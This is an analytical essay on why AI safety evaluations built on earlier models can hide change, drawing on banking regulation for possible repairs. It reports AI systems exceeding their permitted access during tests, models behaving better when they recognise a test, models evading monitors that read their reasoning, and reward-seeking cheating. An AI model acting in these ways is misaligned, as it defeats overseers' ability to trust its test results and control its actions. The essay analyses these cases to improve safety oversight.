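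## Can tests and comparisons based on earlier models hide a change?

Evidence from earlier models can hide a change in a newer one, and Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge parts of this problem in their safety documents. A clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the problems. Tests written for weaker models stop measuring progress, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Even accurate measurements can mislead if developers compare each new model only with its most recent predecessors.

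### How much does a clean record prove?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model called Model 2. In it, Anthropic considers whether these models could have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. A model is misaligned here if a fully informed, reasonable person would find its reasoning unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The misalignment is pervasive if it affects a wide range of situations, and severe if it could contribute to a catastrophe.

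Anthropic combines four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic thinks such misalignment is |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training that the new models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests and other checks of the new models' behaviour | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

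Anthropic trained Mythos 5 and Model 2 in much the same way as their predecessors. It found no severe, pervasive misalignment in those predecessors and believes it would have noticed any, so it expects none in the new models.

Tests and comparisons based on earlier models work only if the new models resemble the old ones. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." Mowshowitz explains how this could happen in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model that understands the risks of a harmful strategy may avoid it until it expects to succeed, which could be well after it first becomes able to try. Weaker models would then show no such behavior in tests, whether or not stronger ones were dangerous.

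The argument also depends on Anthropic's ability to notice misalignment, and so do the behavioural tests. Suppose that if its models were misaligned, the record and the tests would each have a one-in-ten chance of looking clean. If the two are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both look clean. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that misaligned models could hide from every check. The chance that both look clean is then

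0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

With the record alone, the chance of a clean result would be 19%. Adding the tests should have cut that chance to a tenth, but now cuts it by less than half. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models are good at hiding misbehaviour, but accepts that many of its other claims would fail if they were.

Anthropic used experience with earlier models as evidence in its February 2026 risk report and its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It did not yet know that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

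It was one of four such incidents. In each, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It came across the fourth while gathering material for METR, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

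These incidents weaken the assumption that Anthropic would notice a problem promptly. The wider search restores some confidence, although Anthropic relied on Claude to check Claude's own record. The incidents don't show severe, pervasive misalignment, since Claude had been told that its targets weren't real.

Mistakes in training also make the record harder to interpret. Anthropic's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before answering. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to keep suspicious thoughts out of it. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. It had previously thought it had removed almost all such errors. A transcript without suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence about Mythos Preview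 than about Opus 4.6, even if the two models' transcripts look identical.

In June, Anthropic described the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low" in the model's system card. In August, it raised its estimate of risk from misaligned models to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anthropic had also started using Model 2 in a limited set of better-controlled settings before allowing wider internal use.

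Anthropic (2025) addressed the weakness more directly in an earlier pilot risk report. It set conditions that later models had to meet before the same safety argument could cover them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet them. Such conditions stop a company from automatically applying an old conclusion to a new model.

METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore assess Anthropic's reasoning but not search the underlying record.

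The record is evidence against any fault that Anthropic's usual training would produce every time, because several generations of models would probably have shown it. It is much weaker evidence against a fault that appears only above a certain level of ability.

### When newer models outgrow the tests

A low score on a good test can show that a model is unable to do something dangerous. If the model scores high, the test no longer rules out that ability, but it doesn't prove the model has it, because the real task may be harder than the test. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them.

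The table shows how this hides progress. It applies the formula behind Epoch AI's capability index to an invented test of difficulty 100, with the steepness parameter, a, set to 0.1.

| Model's ability | Score | Gain since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | – |
| 110 | 73% | 23 points |
| 120 | 88% | 15 points |
| 130 | 95% | 7 points |
| 140 | 98% | 3 points |

Each model improves on the last by the same amount, but the scores make progress appear to slow. If the test has 100 questions, chance alone could produce the final three-point gain. A developer using this test would easily see a jump from 100 to 120 but could miss one from 130 to 150.

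Mythos Preview had already scored close to the maximum on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, it gave weight to the model's limited ability to generate ideas and make strategic judgements. Mowshowitz thought the evidence suggested that the model gave users substantial help, and he accused the company of moving the goalposts. Anthropic had reason to consider ideas and strategy, since both matter in developing a new weapon, but measuring them is harder than marking answers about virology.

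The same thing happened with AI research. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on Opus 4.6 and automated research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and had seen five passages missing from the public version, so a lack of access alone does not explain its criticism. According to Axios, Anthropic was itself less confident by August, partly because tests built from separate tasks no longer captured its models' gains.

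Anthropic's answer was a harder test. CoBench asks a model to find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved, and leaves out those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mowshowitz reports these scores:

| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic associates with fully replacing its research staff | 85% |

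CoBench shows a difference that barely appears on a broader measure. Model 2 is 12.5 percentage points ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, a lead equivalent to about a month of progress. Specialisation may partly explain the gap, because Anthropic intended Model 2 for internal use.

Replacing old tests can also hide progress if developers keep removing the problems that their latest model can solve. Suppose a test starts with 100 problems. The current model reliably solves 50, so the developer removes them. The next model can solve 80 of the original 100, which gives it 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%. If the developer then removes all 80 and a third model can solve 90 of the original problems, it scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. The score has fallen even though the third model can solve more of the original problems. A fixed alarm at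 85% also becomes harder to reach, because a model would have to solve about 93 of the original problems after the first round of removals and 97 after the second. Developers can avoid this by running old and new models on the same version of the test.

The way developers score refusals can also distort comparisons. In some biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a success, to avoid underestimating what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. As a result, a newer model that refuses more often will score higher even if it knows no more biology. OpenAI has also been replacing two of its older tests for the Critical level, so results for GPT-6 Astra don't all continue the earlier series.

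Expert judgement can fill some of these gaps, because experts can notice a fatal mistake in a model's otherwise plausible plan, which a multiple-choice test would miss. But researchers who use new models every day may judge each new model against the last, and they may have a stake in the new one's release. For biology, Anthropic supplements judgement with strict filters on requests. It has no equally simple precaution for AI research, because its own staff use the models that could speed up that research.

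### What happens when a model knows it is being tested?

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. In one exchange, it told the researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Developers have since made checking for this awareness a regular part of their safety assessments.

AI companies usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. These counts give only a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. They also depend on how realistic the tests are, so two companies' rates aren't directly comparable. According to system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI found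 in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

measured rate = (1 − r) × u + r × k

Here r is the share of tests that a model recognises, u is how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and k is how often it misbehaves when it does. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of the cases they take to be real and never in cases they recognise as tests. The older model recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 60%.

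| Model | Share of tests recognised | Actual rate of misbehaviour | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Newer | 60% | 10% | 4% |

The newer model seems more than twice as safe, although only its ability to spot a test has changed. Analysts could look only at transcripts in which the model seems unaware of the test, but those may come from the easiest tests, and in some of them the model would still have recognized the test without saying so.

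An Anthropic experiment shows that describing a task as a test can affect one model and not another. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue rewards by any available means, and it often cheated on a set of coding tasks. When the researchers described the exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often explained in its reasoning that this was the expected behavior. The same description made no significant difference to the version from before the extra training. Mowshowitz, who quotes the results, notes that the retrained model had become much more aware of tests and graders. Anthropic deliberately created an extreme case, but the experiment shows why researchers can't correct every model's score by the same amount.

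This makes some apparently clear improvements hard to interpret. After one of its systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its permitted scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A difference that large probably reflects some real improvement. But six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should interpret the results alongside its findings on test awareness and the limits of its monitoring. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, which matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still fail in a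 new situation.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Claude had good reason to do so in the four cybersecurity incidents, because its instructions described a simulation. Making tests more realistic makes them harder for a model to recognize, but it can also make this mistake more likely, since a model that has seen many realistic simulations may mistake real work for another one.

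Anthropic believes that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments, though it lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than it thinks. Mowshowitz objects that awareness would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. That seems right, because the tests are meant to catch models with harmful aims, and those models have the most reason to behave well when they think they are being watched. A well-behaved model's results remain informative even if it recognises every test, since it has no harmful aims to conceal.

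Developers can partly avoid this problem by monitoring real work. Anthropic uses Claude models to screen records of its staff's AI use, and researchers then read about 50 of the most worrying cases each week. The monitoring does not cover all internal use, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps. When asked to guess, Mythos 5 and Model 2 did not name the main gaps.

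### Small steps from a moving baseline

Developers often describe a new model by comparing it with a recent one. Anthropic said that Model 2 "does not display a capability jump of the degree observed" between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That earlier jump was one of the largest on record, so a much smaller one could still be a major advance. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk situations, while the launch announcement quoted an outside tester who called its performance a "meaningful step change". A model can be safer per request and more dangerous overall. If it fails half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half.

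Marginal-risk analysis uses other developers' models as the baseline. Anthropic's current policy defines it as arguing that the company's systems pose relatively lower risks given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its earlier policy promised to reduce absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise because it thought a responsible developer that paused alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace, and would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

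The case for marginal analysis is strongest when attackers can easily switch from one model to another. Suppose two developers each have a similarly capable model, and the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 3% if both release, 2.8% if only one does and 1% if neither does. A developer that holds back alone reduces the risk by only 0.2 percentage points and gives up any benefit its model would have brought, so each can truthfully call its own contribution small. But neither would be right to call the whole 3% unavoidable, because the risk would fall by two points if both held back.

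The same reasoning can let the risk rise one release at a time. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and two developers take turns releasing models, each under a rule that a release may add no more than 0.2 percentage points to the risk from all the models already available. If every release adds the full 0.2 points, the risk reaches 1.2% after the first and 3% after the tenth, and neither developer has broken its rule. A fixed limit of 2% would have stopped them after the fifth. A VaR estimate based on a rolling window adjusts to rising volatility in much the same way. If volatility grows by 2% a month, an estimate based on the past year stays only about 12% too low, even though volatility doubles in three years.

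Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict their use of this argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards, but OpenAI could still lower its standards several times if the weakest developer keeps lowering its own.

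If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal analysis in deciding to continue, it must explain its decision in more detail. It must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but if marginal analysis plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

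Anthropic has also promised to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. It would delay its own development if necessary. The two developers in the example could reach the 1% outcome this way, but only if each can verify what the other is doing.

The EU's code of practice allows a narrower comparison. A developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it foresees no materially different danger, the new model scores no higher on relevant quick tests apart from a negligible margin of error, and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. The developer can then skip some work, such as certain outside evaluations. The reference model must normally have had a full assessment, so a developer can't chain together many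 unexamined models. But if the quick tests are saturated, two models with quite different abilities could get the same score. Negligible margins could also add up if the developer kept replacing the reference with a slightly stronger model, which it could avoid by keeping one reference for the whole series.

Anthropic has also promised to estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards for each danger it covers, and to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution to the total is small. These estimates would reveal the steady increase in the two-developer example. A comparison with competitors could have hidden the August change from "very low" to "low", especially if their risks had risen too. However, Mowshowitz points out that these labels have no strict definition, so readers can't tell how large the change was.

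Anthropic did give numbers for novel biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given well-resourced group would try to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that each attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful weapon would be used within a decade at 5% to 20%. With ten such groups, multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of estimates Anthropic cites. Mowshowitz thinks even the upper figure is too low. The range is so wide that the true risk could rise tenfold, for example from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500, and still fall within it.

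## Which of banking's repairs would work for AI?

Simple limits and inside examiners are the banking repairs most likely to work for AI, because both still work when a forecast of the next model is wrong. Larger safety margins and harsher scenarios would also help, but someone has to decide how large or harsh to make them, usually based on the past. None of these repairs gives an AI developer anything like bank capital. But unlike a bank, which cannot postpone a crash, a developer decides when to train its next model.

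### Where banks and AI developers differ

A bank finds out quickly when its risk model is wrong. If volatility triples and VaR stays the same, losses exceed it about once a week, so managers know within a month. An AI developer that has set its alarm too close to a capability threshold may notice nothing until a model has passed both. A calm record is therefore more dangerous in AI, because people don't see a run of small losses that would show they are relying on that record too much.

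Capital absorbs losses from any cause. A bank with £8 of capital survives a £5 loss whether it comes from bad mortgages, fraud or something its risk managers never considered, so regulators could partly make up for poor models by multiplying VaR by three. AI developers have no single safeguard that works against every kind of failure. Filters that block questions about pathogens are no use once someone has stolen the model's weights, and better security doesn't help if the model itself misbehaves. Insurance might pay for the damage from a cyberattack, but no reserve could make up for a pandemic that killed millions. Banking is therefore a weaker guide to remedies for AI, and underestimating risk is a more serious mistake in AI than in banking.

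Some harms from AI would also be irreversible. After a bank fails, a government can rescue it or repay its depositors, and regulators can write better rules, as they did after 2008. But nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. A developer may therefore get no chance to learn from its first catastrophe, and its record will look clean until then.

The upward trend in AI capabilities has more mixed effects. Market returns fluctuate around a small average, so a bank can't know whether it will ever face another crisis like 2008. A developer can be fairly sure that its models will eventually pass a fixed threshold, but mainly doesn't know when. A calm record therefore leads a bank to underestimate how much it could lose, and a developer to overestimate how long it has to prepare. The trend also makes some false alarms less wasteful. A bank pays every year for capital it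 doesn't end up needing, but a developer that finishes its security work six months early will probably still use that work later.

### Sizing margins by the largest jump anywhere

Stressed VaR made banks use the worst year for their portfolio as well as the most recent one. An AI developer could do something similar by sizing its safety margins for the largest jump measured at any lab, in any ability. For now that might be Claude Mythos Preview's lead of about seven months in exploiting software flaws, or 13 months at the top of Epoch AI's range. If tests are three months apart and progress is otherwise on trend, a developer that has never seen a jump in biology might have accepted a three-month margin. Adding the jump would raise that to ten months, or 16 to be more cautious.

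Pooling the record in this way makes a large difference. Suppose a developer tracks ten dangerous abilities and has data from 12 releases, and all the jumps are independent and come from the same process. If each margin allows only for the largest past jump in its own ability, each ability has a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding that allowance at the next release. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

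1 − (12/13)¹⁰ = 55%

If every margin instead allows for the largest of all 120 past jumps, the chance falls to 10 in 130, or about 8%. The gap would be smaller in practice because abilities tend to improve together.

Jumps in hacking ability may also be a poor guide to jumps in biology. A computer can check whether an attack on software worked, so developers can train models on hacking by trial and reward far more easily than on laboratory work. But a developer that borrows too large a jump from another field errs on the side of caution.

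The drawback is that the alarm comes early for every ability that doesn't improve suddenly. In the example, a developer would begin preparing for dangerous biology seven months sooner than it otherwise would. That seems acceptable if the alarm only triggers planning and security work, but much less acceptable if it stops a release.

Stressed VaR made banks hold much more capital in quiet years, but in March 2020 American shares fell further in one day than on any day in the 2008 window. A margin based on the largest known jump could likewise be too small for a later one. The extreme period also has to go into the margin rather than the baseline, so that the alarm comes earlier. Anthropic put its fastest period into the baseline of its threshold for AI research, which raised the threshold and made the alarm later.

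### Scenarios that go beyond the record

A regulator or developer can also imagine a jump in capability that has never happened. Suppose a new model makes 18 months' worth of progress in biology, and testers discover this two weeks after the company's staff began using it. The company has to say who could have copied the model by then, how quickly it could cut off access, and how long it would take to bring its security up to the higher standard. If the security upgrade would take four months, the company knows it has to speed that up.

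In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study that Microsoft published, the law professor Kathryn Judge examines what the designers of AI tests could learn from bank stress tests. She explains that a bank that does badly usually has to build up capital by paying out less to its shareholders. An AI developer that fails a test has no such standard remedy. It can't turn this year's profits directly into security, and may have to hold back the model until the security work is done.

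Judge also argues that the benefits of a stress test depend on the conditions under which regulators run it. Like Frame and colleagues, she credits much of the 2009 test's success to the Treasury's backing, for which Congress had provided $700 billion. Without a way to contain the fallout, she writes, regulators hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal bad news.

An AI regulator would have the same problem. Announcing that a company couldn't protect a dangerous model from theft would tell thieves which company to target. The regulator would first need an equivalent of the $700 billion, such as the power to delay the model or a team of government security experts ready to help.

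Banks also run their own stress tests, and this practice would work for AI without any such backstop. Judge notes that these tests give supervisors a separate view of how well a bank manages risk. Similarly, a supervisor could learn a good deal from watching an AI company work through the biology scenario, even if the supervisor ignored the final answer.

The hard part is deciding how severe the scenario should be. Regulators' scenarios before 2008 were mostly too mild, and recent AI forecasts have erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who overestimated it, slightly, were mostly the heads of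 AI companies. A scenario built on the experts' central forecast would therefore have been milder than what happened.

This is a good reason to start with forecasts from the fast end of the range. It doesn't show how extreme the scenarios should be, since 18 months is a short record and progress was unusually quick. Designers can err on the harsh side if companies use the scenarios to plan, because overshooting then does little harm. It does much more harm if failing a scenario blocks a model.

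### Starting from the disaster

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that could cause it, which avoids the argument about how severe a scenario to test. The Basel Committee recommended such tests in 2009, and Britain's Financial Services Authority began requiring them the following year. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, could have asked how far interest rates had to rise before losses on its bonds wiped out its equity. By the end of 2022 its unrealised losses were almost as large as its equity, so the answer was not much higher than the rates it already faced.

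An AI developer can use the condition for a safety margin in the same way. Suppose its margin is ten months of progress at the normal pace, its tests are three months apart and it needs four months to strengthen its safeguards. Normal progress can use up seven months of the margin before the stronger safeguards are ready, so any jump equal to more than three months of progress can use up the rest. Even without a jump, progress 43% faster than the trend can use up the whole margin.

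The developer can work out these two figures without a forecast, and they are easier to discuss than how fast AI will improve. Mythos Preview's lead was about seven months, and METR's central estimate of Anthropic's recent pace is about twice the earlier one. A developer with this margin would have to conclude that it was relying on luck.

For harms that don't depend on a margin, engineers have a similar method called fault tree analysis. An analyst writes down a disaster, lists the combinations of failures that could produce it, and then does the same for each failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting this method and several other safety engineering tools to AI. Suppose an outsider can steal a model only by getting into a server and copying a huge file unnoticed, while one employee with the right permissions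 could do it alone. The employee's route needs only one failure, so the company should probably deal with it first.

It is hard to know how much reverse stress tests have helped banks, because banks generally don't publish the results and no capital formula uses them. A bank can satisfy the requirement by describing a failure so extreme that nobody feels obliged to act. The test has no threshold that triggers action, so it causes no false alarms, but it would help an AI developer only if someone had the authority to insist on changes afterwards.

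### Could developers set limits on risk itself?

Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds the ideal kind of limit, and Touzet and colleagues give a further reason to want them. A capability score is an input to a risk estimate, but a company or regulator needs the estimate itself to decide whether to accept a risk. Two models might score the same on a biology test even though one has strict filters and anyone can download the other. A capability threshold would treat them alike, although they pose quite different dangers to the public.

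Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and find that mature industries often require risk modelling and tie it to international standards. They sketch one possible system for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a preset limit. They leave policymakers to set the limit, because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept.

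The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well enough. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She finds it difficult to put a confident upper bound on the risk even for the next few months. The same problem would limit outside auditors, who can't verify a claim that no company has stated precisely.

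The existing numbers support her view. Anthropic's figures for novel biological weapons allow a risk anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. If the law set a limit of 1 in 1,000, a company could honestly pick an estimate above or below it. A precise figure from that range might do harm by reassuring people, as VaR did.

A risk model can be useful even when its total is unreliable. Anthropic's calculation multiplies several probabilities, so a safeguard that halves the chance of an attempt succeeding also halves the total risk, wherever the true figure falls in the range. Developers could use such models to choose between safeguards well before anyone could use them to approve a release. A regulator could also require action whenever the upper estimate exceeds the limit, but with a range this wide it should expect frequent false alarms.

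All five industries in the survey combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which must hold however unlikely a failure seems. Nuclear reactor designers, for instance, must show that a reactor can withstand a specified list of accidents. Touzet and colleagues want the same mix for AI, but strong guarantees are hard to give for a system that developers train instead of designing part by part. They call for research into provably safe AI components.

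That research may take years. In the meantime, firm rules can apply to a developer's conduct, such as how much computing power it uses or how long it waits before using a new model.

### Limits that ignore the risk model

Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, includes a crude limit of this kind. Its leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe they seem. Suppose a bank has exposures of $1,000 billion and its risk calculations reduce them to $200 billion of risk-weighted assets. A capital requirement of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets comes to $9 billion, while the leverage ratio requires $30 billion. If a few calm years cut the risk-weighted figure to $150 billion, the first requirement drops to $6.75 billion and the second stays at $30 billion.

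In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Haldane and his colleague Vasileios Madouros found that, for about 100 large banks, simple leverage ratios at the end of 2006 were better than risk-weighted ratios at distinguishing the banks that later failed from the survivors. But a 3% minimum leverage ratio would have required only $1.5 billion of capital against UBS's $50 billion of super senior mortgage securities, a small fraction of what the bank lost on them.

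A rule that ignores risk also gives false alarms. In April 2020, as safe assets poured into American banks, the Federal Reserve let large banks leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of the leverage ratio for a year. In ordinary times, a bank at the limit has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones that earn more, because both need the same capital. Regulators therefore use the ratio alongside risk-based requirements.

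The closest AI equivalent is a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers such caps to blocking models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. A cap doesn't require anyone to measure a model's abilities, so it avoids the risk of missing a jump in those abilities because a test was saturated or the model recognised it.

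A cap would have weaknesses too. If it froze computing power but algorithms kept improving as fast as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a company would still gain 3× a year instead of 9×, which is half as many doublings. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly because researchers need computing power for their experiments, but companies would also work harder on efficiency. A cap would also hold back harmless research every year, even when no dangerous model was on the way.

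### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In late November 2026 Anthropic adopted two time limits of its own, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the first limit: Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The second bars the company from using any model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until 14 days after that model is trained.

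Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For the speed limit he suggested a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Two sets of forecasts suggest how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Event it would delay | Estimated delay | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
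| One delay of six weeks in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
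| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because it happens once and the company's other research continues. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to one model after another. Even so, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Both forecasts rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland calls the uncertainty high and thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

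Critics consider the 14-day wait far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models will bring AI beyond its makers' control, so the waits would total 84 days. He objects in particular that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do. Amodei thinks even six weeks is a substantial concession, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

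However, days of delay may be the wrong measure of the pause in pretraining. Amodei said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six extra weeks of that work are useful if they leave the next model better protected, even if they delay it only slightly. If the company needed four months to strengthen its safeguards, six weeks would cover about a third of that time.

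Outsiders can't easily check whether the pause worked, or whether Anthropic gave anything up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A one-off delay that a company chooses for itself lacks the main advantage of a leverage ratio, which applies whether or not the bank thinks it is necessary.

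The 14-day wait is closer to a rule, but it depends on a judgement about which models advance the frontier. A company that compares each model with the one just before it could avoid the wait entirely through a series of small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), instead proposes comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small gains add up until a model is covered. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor and could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over.

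This proposal would begin with a wait of at least ten days and might extend it to 90. It is stricter than Anthropic's rule because it blocks almost all internal use of a new model, whereas Anthropic's staff can still use one for work other than capabilities research. The wait may need to grow as models improve, since some faults appear only on long tasks or when many copies of a model work together. According to annawang, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes much further and would allow only models trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

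A wait is a small false alarm whenever the model turns out to be safe. During a 14-day wait, researchers have to use the second-best model for some of their work. That is much less disruptive than a margin that mistakenly halts a release, and the company can predict when it will happen.

### Examiners inside the company

American regulators keep teams of examiners inside the largest banks, and Anthropic drew on this example when it let METR staff work inside the company. According to Syzov's *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.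 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and must be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

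Inside access has already uncovered something the public couldn't have known. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one that the speed-up from AI was below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference matters because Anthropic had promised to act if the factor reached two.

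METR's work doesn't depend on a forecast, but its evidence was still noisy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmark scores. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. According to METR, much of the evidence it had to leave out was also open to several interpretations; better access can't settle a question that the company's own researchers find unclear.

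It is also a small operation. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. For the reviews it published in November, METR also had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Those redaction terms are broader than the ones Anthropic announced in October, so later reports should show whether the narrower terms make a practical difference.

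In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. This is the most important difference from banking, where examiners have a legal right to be inside a bank and their agencies can order it to change.

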